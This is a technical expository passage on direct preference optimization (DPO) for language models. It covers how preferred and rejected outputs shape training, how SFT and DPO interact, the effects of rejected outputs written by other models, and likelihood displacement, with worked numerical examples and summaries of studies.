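Wang and colleagues train a policy with DPO and let the finished model answer prompts it did not train on. These answers are the endpoints. The researchers then return to earlier checkpoints and ask whether a small training step on the preferred outputs alone, or on the rejected outputs alone, would have made the endpoints more likely.

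To calculate this, let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ be the SFT loss on the endpoints and $\mathcal{L}$ the part of the training loss under study. The score is the inner product of their gradients:

$$\delta(\mathcal{L}) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}.$$

The score is positive if a step on $\mathcal{L}$ moves the policy towards its eventual answers and negative if it moves the policy away from them. Gradients add, so the score for the whole DPO loss is the sum of a score for the preferred outputs and a score for the rejected ones. Tracking log-probabilities, as Ren and Sutherland did, shows only the combined effect. The score is an approximation, but Wang and colleagues found that it matched the actual change after one step almost perfectly.

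The method was applied to Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Both models were trained with SFT on ordinary conversations, then with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose outputs come from other models. The familiar prompts were UltraFeedback prompts held out from training. The new prompts came from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, a separate collection of similar requests.

| Prompts | Part of the update | Early in training | Late in training |
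|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Preferred outputs | Towards the final answers | Towards the final answers |
| Familiar | Rejected outputs | No clear steering | No clear steering |
| New | Preferred outputs | Towards the final answers | Away from them |
| New | Rejected outputs | Away from the final answers | Towards them |

The results for familiar prompts come from Pythia. On these prompts, the preferred outputs mostly determined the direction of the update, and DPO behaved much like SFT. On new prompts, the preferred and rejected parts of the update swapped roles in both models, between steps 120 and 150 for Qwen and between steps 3,000 and 6,000 for Pythia. The full DPO update pointed towards the final answers throughout.

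Wang and colleagues tested whether a push away from the final answers is harmful interference or a useful restraint. They removed the preferred or rejected outputs from training during the period when each pushed away from those answers. Removing the rejected outputs early on lowered the win rate against the SFT model, and so did removing the preferred outputs later. Each therefore seems to restrain the other usefully. Early on, the rejected outputs keep the policy from following the preferred ones too strongly.

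Wang and colleagues then started with more weight on the preferred outputs and gradually shifted it to the rejected ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary DPO beat the SFT model in 72% of comparisons, and several of these schedules reached 84% to 88%. For Llama3-8B, the win rate rose from 67% to between 70% and 78%. These figures are not corrected for length, which matters because AI judges can favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

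The schedules also seem to conflict with the removal tests. The schedule chosen for Pythia uses no rejected outputs for the first 2,500 steps, which covers much of the period in which leaving them out did harm. The removal tests scored the policy at that early stage, so later training may make up the loss, but the apparent conflict makes it harder to say how necessary the early restraint from rejected outputs is.

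The two parts also swapped roles at about the same point in a single run of online DPO, where Qwen3-1.7B wrote both outputs and a reward model ranked them. The swap therefore seems to come from the DPO loss and the stage of training rather than from the use of other models' outputs.

Rejected outputs might matter more on new prompts because a preferred output mainly shows how to answer a particular kind of question, while a lesson about what to avoid applies more widely. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why DPO often generalises better than SFT. They haven't shown that it does, since an endpoint is only the answer the model ended up giving, which may not be a good one.

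### SFT alone, DPO alone and the two in sequence

Skipping SFT and training on triplets from the start usually works poorly. *Zephyr* (2023), an early and influential study of DPO on UltraFeedback, tested this on the base version of Mistral 7B. DPO alone scored 4.76 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and won 31% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. SFT followed by DPO scored 7.00 and 86%. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) also reports that DPO alone often fails to beat SFT alone.

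Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, looked for the reason. They ran more than a thousand fine-tuning experiments, using 100 to 20,000 examples split in different proportions between SFT pairs and triplets. DPO alone did especially badly on school mathematics. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when prompted to reason step by step. After DPO on 10,000 triplets, it showed some reasoning, but it did not follow the required format and its accuracy barely improved. Using less than 10% of the examples for SFT first improved results on such tests by 15–20%.

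Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, because step-by-step solutions are far from what the base model normally writes. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, helped slightly. DPO's reliance on relative probabilities may also contribute. If both outputs in a triplet reason step by step, comparing them doesn't teach the model whether to reason step by step. SFT makes step-by-step answers more likely, and DPO can then separate good ones from bad ones.

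An apparent exception supports this explanation. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. They ran each version once, so the differences may be noise. DPO needed no SFT here because there were only two possible outputs, the right label and the wrong one. Their probabilities sum to one, so the ratio between them determines both, and lowering the wrong label necessarily raises the right one. Feng and Yang's version of the loss also omits the reference model, and with $\beta$ at 1 it would be exactly the SFT loss. (They used 0.2.)

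The best mix of pairs and triplets depends on the amount of data. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, SFT alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. Above that, the share of triplets in the best mix grew with the number of examples. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

Running SFT and then DPO is still standard practice, according to Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) in *Human or Synthetic?*. They use the preferred outputs for SFT, then the full triplets for DPO. In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both outputs in each synthetic triplet and another model ranked them, for about one cent per helpfulness triplet. Training on a few hundred dollars' worth gave three other models most of the improvement in helpfulness available from this kind of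 data. The improvement came from both stages together, so it doesn't show how much the rejected outputs contributed.

Studies that do separate the stages often find that DPO adds modestly to good SFT:

- *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models on formal reasoning problems whose solutions a program can check. With 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions both solved 7,213 problems at least once. DPO solved 25 that SFT did not, and SFT solved 8 that DPO did not. The more consistent gains were in reliability over repeated attempts.
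- In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human assessors slightly preferred SFT followed by DPO to SFT alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). They judged 36% of the comparisons to be ties.
- Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. DPO improved a score of about 42 by less than 0.3, roughly the variation between repeated samples from the same model.

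DPO can also do worse than SFT on the same data. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) studies code infilling, in which a model must fill a gap in a program without calling functions that don't exist. The rejected outputs were plausible errors written by frontier models. SFT on the preferred outputs matched ORPO, which combines the SFT loss with a contrast between the two outputs, while DPO collapsed on the same data. According to the paper, infilling depends on stopping in the right place. The short preferred outputs show the model where to stop, but the DPO loss can push it towards almost anything that differs from the rejected output, including code that runs past the gap.

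## How do another model's bad outputs differ from the model's own mistakes?

The code-infilling study used errors by frontier models as its rejected outputs, and Olmo 3's developers used the outputs of a small Qwen model. These outputs don't necessarily show the mistakes that the model being trained would make. The model can still learn from them through DPO, but what it learns depends on how often each source produces each kind of answer.

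### What DPO learns from two sources

Suppose that one source writes all the preferred outputs and another writes all the rejected ones, as in the Olmo 3 triplets. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the preferred source writes output $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that the rejected source does. If the two sources write independently of each other, Pan and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest possible DPO loss is

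$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This ideal policy gives each output the reference model's probability multiplied by a ratio, with the results rescaled to sum to one. The ratio is large for outputs that the preferred source writes more often than the rejected source does. The model in training affects this policy only through the reference model, and neither source needs any connection to the model in training.

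The formula follows from the odds between two outputs. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, show that at the minimum of the loss, the policy's odds between $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor from the data. That factor is the odds that the data prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, raised to the power $1/\beta$. With independent sources, a triplet that prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ turns up with probability $\pi_w(y_1)\,\pi_l(y_2)$, and the opposite triplet with probability $\pi_w(y_2)\,\pi_l(y_1)$. Dividing one by the other gives

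$$\frac{\pi_w(y_1)/\pi_l(y_1)}{\pi_w(y_2)/\pi_l(y_2)},$$

so each output contributes its own ratio between the sources.

Pan and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning would reach the same policy if the reward for an output were $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. DPO on such triplets therefore resembles training a detector to identify which source produced an output, then rewarding the policy for outputs the detector classifies as coming from the preferred source. Whether this improves the policy's answers depends on how the two sources differ.

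### Three answers to one question

In this example, the San Francisco weather question from earlier has three kinds of answer. Answer A is a correct forecast. Answer B gets the temperature wrong, a mistake the policy often makes. Answer C describes the weather in San Diego, a mistake another model often makes. That other model writes the rejected outputs. All the probabilities are invented.

| | A: correct | B: wrong temperature | C: wrong city |
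|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Preferred source | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rejected source (another model) | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Ideal DPO policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.004 |

Training almost eliminates answers that name the wrong city, but answers with the wrong temperature become slightly more common. The policy rarely named the wrong city before training, so eliminating that mistake frees only 0.05 of probability, which A and B split in proportion to their existing probabilities.

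Both sources write A eighteen times as often as B, so the odds of A to B don't change. About 2.7% of the triplets have A chosen over B (0.90 × 0.03), and another 2.7% have B chosen over A (0.05 × 0.54), so they cancel out. Changing beta doesn't help. At a beta of 0.1, C disappears, but A and B end up at 0.53 and 0.47, still in the ratio of ten to nine.

The result depends heavily on which source the rejected outputs come from. In the next table, the reference model and the preferred source stay the same and beta is 1.

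| Rejected source | Its probabilities for A, B, C | Ideal DPO policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A model that rarely makes mistake B | 0.54, 0.03, 0.43 | 0.52, 0.47, 0.004 |
| A model that almost never makes mistake B | 0.50, 0.01, 0.49 | 0.29, 0.71, 0.002 |
| A model that often makes mistake B | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 |
| The reference model itself | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |

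If the other model makes mistake B, a wrong temperature, much less often than the preferred source does (0.01 against 0.05), DPO makes B the policy's most common answer, because B is a strong sign that an answer came from the preferred source. But if the other model often makes mistake B, its rejected outputs correct the policy about as well as the policy's own would. In this example, the choice of model matters only because models tend to make different mistakes.

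When the reference model writes the rejected outputs and beta is 1, the reference model's probabilities cancel in the formula. Pan and colleagues point out that the ideal policy then matches the preferred source, which is also the target of SFT on the preferred outputs. With a smaller beta, DPO goes past that target, and at 0.1 the formula gives A a probability above 0.999.

That calculation assumes that the reference model generates its outputs once, before training. Pan and colleagues also analyse a version in which the preferred outputs stay fixed but the policy generates new rejected outputs throughout training. They prove that, for small values of beta, each update is close to an SFT update on the preferred outputs plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The rejected outputs have little effect because pushing down a policy's own fresh samples cancels out on average.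 More likely outputs are sampled and pushed down more often, in the proportion that leaves the distribution unchanged.

Experiments with the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B matched this prediction. The preferred outputs came from a pool that included UltraFeedback's. Online DPO scored 79.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and further SFT on the same preferred outputs scored 79.5%. The gap was under 2 points on each of four other tests. So DPO may teach no more than SFT even when the rejected outputs are the policy's own mistakes.

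### What changes when a judge ranks the outputs

In the example, some triplets label the wrong temperature as preferred and the correct forecast as rejected, because the labels depend only on the source of each output. Datasets like UltraFeedback instead use a judge to rank the outputs. A perfect judge would rank A above B every time, and the triplets about B would no longer cancel out.

Pairs that set A against B would still be rare if a judge compared one output from the preferred source with one from the other model. They would make up about 5% of the pairs, compared with 43% if the reference model wrote the second output instead. A judge can correct the direction of the signal about B, but not the shortage of pairs that compare A with B.

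Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the ideal DPO policy is the same wherever the outputs come from. Each output then has a fixed reward, which comparisons with any mixture of other outputs will reveal. However, this result requires a positive chance of sampling every output and enough comparisons to measure every preference, which no real dataset provides. Chen and colleagues also call the result fragile because it fails as soon as preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

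For example, suppose one answer is right but curt, another is warm but wrong, and a third is rude. The judge prefers the curt answer to the warm one 60% of the time. Comparisons with the rude answer depend mostly on manners, so the warm answer beats it 95% of the time and the curt one only 80%. No set of fixed rewards for the three answers produces all three win rates. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, DPO then ranks outputs by their average win rate against the outputs in the data. Once rude answers make up more than 40% of the data, DPO favours the warm, wrong answer over the right one, even though the judge prefers the right one in a direct comparison.

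Rejected outputs from a source with an unusual flaw could have the same effect in practice. If many of them are rude, badly formatted or in the wrong language, avoiding that flaw is enough to get most comparisons right, and the policy may already avoid it.

### Why the ideal policy is only a guide

The formula adjusts each output separately, but in a real network, changing the probability of one output also changes the probabilities of similar ones. If answers B and C share a trait, such as invented figures, training against C may also lower the probability of B. Ren and Sutherland observed this effect when they ran DPO on triplets from other models. ChatGPT's paraphrases of the rejected outputs lost probability faster than its paraphrases of the preferred ones, although training used neither.

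Spillover is the main reason to expect that training against another model's mistakes will reduce the policy's own. But it can also do harm. If C resembles A more than it resembles B, perhaps because both are well-organised forecasts, training against C may lower the probability of the correct answer more than that of the wrong temperature. We can't predict which will happen from the formula alone, because it depends on which outputs the network treats as similar.

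Real training also stops well short of the ideal policy, which Kim, Bae and colleagues attribute to limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. The gap is especially clear at small values of beta, such as the 0.01 used in some experiments. At that value, the formula raises the ratio between the sources to the power of 100, so an output that the preferred source writes only 10% more often would gain a factor of nearly 14,000. One pass through a dataset at a low learning rate moves a policy far less than that. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of training than its end point.

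### How probable other models' outputs are under the policy

In the three-answer example, the policy rarely makes the other model's mistake. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, tested whether other models' outputs are improbable under a policy. They took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with two outputs from the dataset, and had the policy write two more for each prompt. They compared the policy's probability for each of its own outputs with its probability for each of the dataset's outputs.

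| Policy | Before DPO | After DPO on other models' outputs | After DPO on its own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91% | 94% | 91% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT version) | 89% | 90% | 97% |
| Phi-2 (after SFT) | 87% | 84% | 86% |

The table shows the share of comparisons in which the policy's own output was more probable. Training on UltraFeedback's triplets did not consistently bring the policy closer to their outputs. This is less surprising given that the DPO loss can fall without either output in a triplet becoming likely.

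Part of the gap arises because Sun, Li and colleagues sampled with settings that favour likely tokens, which makes the policy's outputs more probable than plain samples would be. They also compared good and bad outputs together, so the figures don't isolate mistakes. Even so, the gap is large and appears in three quite different models. In 3% to 16% of the comparisons, however, the dataset's output was more probable, so some text by other models is well within what the policy might write.

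An output that the policy would almost never write does no harm in use, so making it rarer brings no direct benefit. But every triplet starts with the same weight, so a rejected output like this initially gets the same push as a mistake the policy makes often. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the main weaknesses of training on a fixed dataset, because the policy gets feedback on text it is unlikely to produce and none on its own outputs.

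### When the source stands in for quality

A detector that separates preferred from rejected outputs could rely on their quality or their style, and style identifies a model very reliably. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 outputs from each of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier to identify which model produced each one. It was right 97.1% of the time on outputs not used in training, compared with 20% for guessing.

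The models' outputs differ in more than formatting. In a similar test with four smaller open models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the prompts asked for plain text without lists or bold type, and to 93.0% when they asked for one short paragraph. Shuffling the words barely reduced accuracy, so much of the difference is in which words a model uses. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased the outputs, which suggests that their content differs too. For example, ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations, and Claude shorter, more direct answers.

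Sun, Yin and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same prompt resemble each other more than they resemble another model's answers. On ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, two answers from one model scored 0.66 on average, and two answers from different models scored 0.50. Changing the sampling settings made little difference. When a classifier had to tell apart one model's outputs under two different settings, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

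This resemblance probably explains why SFT on one ChatGPT output made others more likely in Ren and Sutherland's experiments. For the same reason, a negative gradient on one of a model's outputs should also make that model's other outputs less likely, including the good ones. If one model writes most of the rejected outputs in a dataset, the policy can greatly reduce the loss by moving away from that model's style. If the policy never wrote in that style, users would notice little change. In safety training, the policy could reduce the loss this way without changing how it judges harmful requests.

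How likely the model is to learn the shortcut depends on how the dataset pairs its sources. UltraFeedback mixes many models, and the same model can win one comparison and lose the next, so its style predicts the label only as far as the model tends to be better or worse than the others. When all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, style predicts the label perfectly. Choosing two models from the same family reduces the problem. Sun, Yin and colleagues' classifier was only 59.8% accurate at telling apart four sizes of Qwen2.5. This may be one reason the Olmo 3 triplets worked well, since both of their sources were Qwen3 models and much of the difference between them was probably in ability. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

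Length is the best-documented example of a feature that stands in for quality. Ko and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and examined DPO's implicit reward for each preferred output, which is how far training has raised the output's log-probability. The rewards correlated with both GPT-4's quality scores and length. When they kept only the triplets with the largest margins under the policy, the correlation with length weakened while the correlation with quality remained. Models trained on this subset also beat models trained on all the triplets.

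Training a policy on its own outputs can still teach it to write longer answers. In Sun, Li and colleagues' experiments, two rounds of DPO on Llama-3's own outputs made its answers more than a quarter longer on average, while two rounds on UltraFeedback made them about a tenth shorter. If the judge favours long answers, the policy will learn to write them, whichever model wrote the training outputs. Using the policy's own outputs does remove the difference in style between authors, because the same model wrote both outputs in each triplet.

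### Mistakes that the data never contains

DPO gets no direct signal about an output that appears in none of the triplets. Pan and colleagues prove this to show that DPO can't promote an excellent answer missing from the triplets, but their proof doesn't depend on the answer being good, so it also applies to mistakes. If no triplet contains a wrong temperature, DPO can make wrong temperatures rarer only by generalising from other triplets.

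Pan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the choice of rejected outputs often matters little. If two rejected sources differ only on outputs that the preferred source hardly ever writes, the ratio for those outputs can be small with either source, and the ideal policies will then be similar. This argument holds as long as both rejected sources write those outputs reasonably often. It fails in the three-answer example, where the preferred and rejected sources both rarely get the temperature wrong. The ratio is then large, and the policy keeps its mistake.

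Their experiments give the argument limited support. They kept the best available output for each prompt as the preferred one and varied the quality of the rejected one over four levels. With UltraFeedback's prompts, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% across those levels, compared with 12.7% before training. But every rejected output came from an existing dataset or from Mistral models, and the experiments did not vary whether the policy would have written those outputs itself.

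The overlap between another model's errors and the policy's own must therefore be measured, and it may be larger than their differences in style suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happened substantially more often if the models were accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

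Strong models thus seem to make many of the same mistakes but word them in recognisably different ways. A rejected output from another strong model may well contain the policy's own mistake in unfamiliar wording. Whether DPO then corrects the policy depends on whether the network generalises from the mistake or from the wording. These two studies can't show which happens, because they compared short answers and probabilities rather than written responses. Older datasets look less promising, because if shared errors are most common among accurate models, a strong policy today probably shares fewer mistakes with a weak model from 2023.

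Mistakes that models share can also go uncorrected and unnoticed. If the ratio of the policy's mistake to correct answers is the same in the preferred source as in the rejected source, DPO provides no signal against the mistake. A judge that makes the same mistake won't flag it either. This is most likely when strong models fill all of these roles, because their errors overlap most.

### An ideal source of rejected outputs

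If the source matters this much, which one would be best? Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive an answer. They assume that the preferred outputs come from the reference model, which is roughly true if developers have already run SFT on those outputs. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that training should reach, the ideal source of rejected outputs is

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

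We get the same expression from Pan and colleagues' formula if we put the reference model in place of the preferred source and solve for the rejected source. It favours outputs that the reference model writes too often compared with the target. Developers disagree about whether rejected outputs should be much worse than the preferred ones or only slightly worse. Won and colleagues argue that rejected outputs should reflect the change that the policy needs to make, rather than aim for either kind of gap.

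Suppose the target probabilities in the weather example are 0.90 for the correct forecast and 0.05 for each mistake. With beta at 1, the ideal source of rejected outputs writes the correct forecast (A) with probability 0.06, the wrong temperature (B) with 0.93 and the wrong city (C) with 0.01. Almost all the rejected outputs should therefore contain B, the policy's own mistake. Another model could supply them if it produced these mistakes in the right proportions.

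Won and colleagues confirmed the result in a small simulation with a known target distribution. DPO recovered the target, and four other preference losses did not get as close. The target is unknown in real training, but the formula is still informative about ordinary settings. With beta at 0.1, the ideal source in the example produces A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.52 and 0.05, close to the reference model's 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Samples from the SFT model, tilted slightly towards its mistakes, would come near the ideal.

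## Why can the preferred output become less likely during training?

The DPO loss can improve while both outputs in a triplet become less likely. The preferred output often does lose probability, and it isn't obvious why, since every update also pushes its probability up. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where preferred outputs become less likely on average while the preference loss improves. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to outputs that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Much of it is probably benign, since DPO has improved many models. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, because few solutions are correct and probability that leaves one of them will mostly go to wrong answers.

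The two main explanations concern how softmax redistributes probability and how the network represents the preferred and rejected outputs internally.

### Pushing down an unlikely token

Training that lowers a token's probability reverses the SFT update. The token's score falls by one minus its probability, and every other token's score rises by its own probability, so the most likely of the other tokens rise the most.

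Suppose a policy gives four tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training takes one step of size 1 on the scores.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After a push down on token 4 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After a push down on token 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Pushing down token 1, the most likely token, raises the probability of all the others (token 4 rises from 0.010 to 0.012). Pushing down token 4 instead raises only token 1's probability. The other three scores all rise, but token 1's rises by 0.70, token 2's by 0.20 and token 3's by 0.09. Softmax then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one, which leaves tokens 2 and 3 less likely than before.

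Token 1's probability rose by 0.10, but token 4's was only 0.01 before the update. More than nine tenths of the increase came from tokens 2 and 3, which the update did not target. If token 3 were a word in the preferred output, an update aimed at a different word would have cut its probability by over a third.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier, they prove that pushing down one token always lowers its probability and always raises that of the most likely other token. If all tokens start out equally likely, the others share the lost probability equally. The more the distribution is concentrated on a few tokens, and the less likely the pushed-down token already is, the more probability shifts from the rest to the most likely token. In a simulation with 50 tokens, they pushed down one with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The most likely token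 gained probability, while even three others that had been fairly likely lost a lot. When they pushed down the most likely token instead, those three gained.

The source of the rejected outputs matters because another model's outputs contain more tokens to which the policy assigns low probability than the policy's own outputs do, and lowering the probability of such tokens causes the strongest squeezing. But most words in any fluent text are fairly predictable from the words before them, so only some of the tokens in another model's output should cause strong squeezing.

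### Where the probability went in a DPO run

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect by running DPO on the full triplets, using the models whose SFT they had tracked. The preferred output's log-probability rose at first and then fell, though more slowly than the rejected output's. Paraphrases of both also became less likely. By the end of training, nearly every output they were tracking had lost probability, which must have moved to other outputs.

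They found it by going through the preferred output one position at a time, giving the policy the words before that position and recording the log-probability of the policy's most likely next token. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For an output of 100 tokens, that would mean the typical probability of the top token rose from about 0.32 to 0.53. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred output itself by less, from −130 to −90.

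The policy predicts each of these top tokens from the preceding part of the preferred output, so together they don't form an output that the policy would write. The sum measures how concentrated the policy's predictions have become. Greater concentration strengthens whatever the policy already favoured before DPO, so it doesn't necessarily make the predictions better. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration is why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after long DPO training.

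On their account, a longer SFT stage should also strengthen the squeezing, because it makes the policy's predictions more concentrated and eventually makes the rejected outputs less likely. They compared no SFT, one pass and ten passes before DPO, and the tracked outputs lost probability faster after more SFT. However, these log-probabilities reflect the upward and downward pushes together, so they can't show that the downward push alone caused the faster loss.

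### The missing upward push

The four-token example leaves out half of the DPO update, the upward push on the preferred output. Suppose token 3 is the preferred output and token 4 the rejected one, and we add an upward push on token 3 as large as the downward push on token 4. The probabilities become 0.61, 0.17, 0.21 and 0.003. Token 3's probability more than doubles, and token 1's probability, which rose so much before, now falls.

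The side effects of the two pushes cancel. The downward push on the rejected token raises every score in proportion to its token's probability, and the upward push on the preferred token lowers every score by the same amounts. This leaves only an increase of 1 in the preferred token's score and a decrease of 1 in the rejected token's. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if both outputs are single tokens and the network's internal representation of the input stays fixed, the preferred token can never lose probability. The squeezing effect was derived in this same setting, so squeezing alone can't explain likelihood displacement there.

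Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when they act in the same context, but reply that the contexts usually differ. Two long outputs share the input, but once their wording diverges, each later token follows different words, and the upward push in one context no longer cancels the squeezing in the other. This reply is incomplete, because if two contexts had nothing in common, the squeezing in the rejected output's context would not affect the preferred output. For the preferred output to become less likely, the contexts must be different enough that the pushes don't cancel but similar enough that the downward push carries over.

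### "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues argue that the fall comes from changes in the network's internal representations, which the simple setting holds fixed. They first showed that displacement can occur in a nearly minimal experiment, where the model was given a statement and had to reply with a single token to show whether it agreed. After a short SFT stage on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen input with one preferred and one rejected token. They repeated this with ten different inputs and averaged the results.

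| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability, start to lowest point | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
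| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to variants of the preferred token, such as the same word in lower case or with a space in front, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

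Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, long outputs or the SFT stage. This experiment used one training example and one-token outputs, and the results were similar without SFT. It is also evidence against squeezing as a full explanation. "No" was by far the most likely token in OLMo-1B at the start, so lowering the probability of "Never" should have shifted probability towards "No".

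"Yes" can gain because of how a language model computes its scores. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, called its hidden embedding. Each token $t$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, called its unembedding $W_t$, and the token's score is the inner product $W_t \cdot h$. Training on a triplet of single tokens moves $h$ in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

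In an invented example, each token has two numbers, the first for denial and the second for emphasis. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 2) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −2), which points towards less denial and less emphasis. If $h$ moves by a tenth of this difference, the score of "Never" falls by 0.7, that of "No" falls by 0.2, and that of "Yes" rises by 0.2. The score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", which is the aim of training on the triplet, but because "Never" is a stronger form of "No", moving away from it has also brought the model closer to "Yes".

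Training also changes the unembeddings themselves, and that part of the update always helps the preferred token. The outcome depends on which effect is larger. In the theorem of Razin and colleagues, the preferred token's log-probability is under more downward pressure the larger this sum is:

$$W_{+}\cdot W_{-} \;+\; \sum_{z} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\; W_z\cdot\big(W_{+}-W_{-}\big).$$

The first term is large when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second runs over all the other tokens $z$, and is large when tokens that are already likely lie in the direction $h$ is moving. A companion theorem shows that the tokens aligned with this direction gain the most.

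### A score for predicting displacement

With longer outputs there is a hidden embedding at every position, and the similarity between these embeddings matters as well. The full theorem adds up the inner products between every position in the preferred output and every position in the rejected one, each with its own coefficient, and subtracts the corresponding sum for the preferred output with itself. Most of the coefficients turn out to be positive in practice. Razin and colleagues set them all to one, which gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

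$$\text{CHES} = \Big(\sum_{k} h^{+}_{k}\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_{k'} h^{-}_{k'}\Big) \;-\; \Big\|\sum_{k} h^{+}_{k}\Big\|^2.$$

Here $h^{+}_{k}$ is the hidden embedding from which the policy predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred output, and $h^{-}_{k'}$ is the counterpart for the rejected output. A high score means that the policy represents the two outputs similarly, so lowering the probability of the rejected output tends to lower that of the preferred output too. Because the score depends on the policy as well as the text, the same triplet can cause this problem for one model but not another.

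To test the score, they calculated it for every triplet in UltraFeedback, picked groups of 512 triplets ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. For all the models they tried, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how the likelihood of the preferred outputs changed. Those outputs became more likely in the groups with low scores and much less likely in the groups with high scores. Two simpler measures failed the same test, one based on how many edits would turn one output into the other and one that compared only the final hidden embeddings. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

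Length may explain part of this success. The hidden embeddings of different outputs nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected output adds more positive terms to the score. In the high-scoring triplets, the rejected output was often longer than the preferred one. Length was not one of the two simpler measures, so the comparison doesn't show how well length alone would have done. Razin and colleagues use a version of the score that corrects for length when choosing training data.

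### How the two explanations fit together

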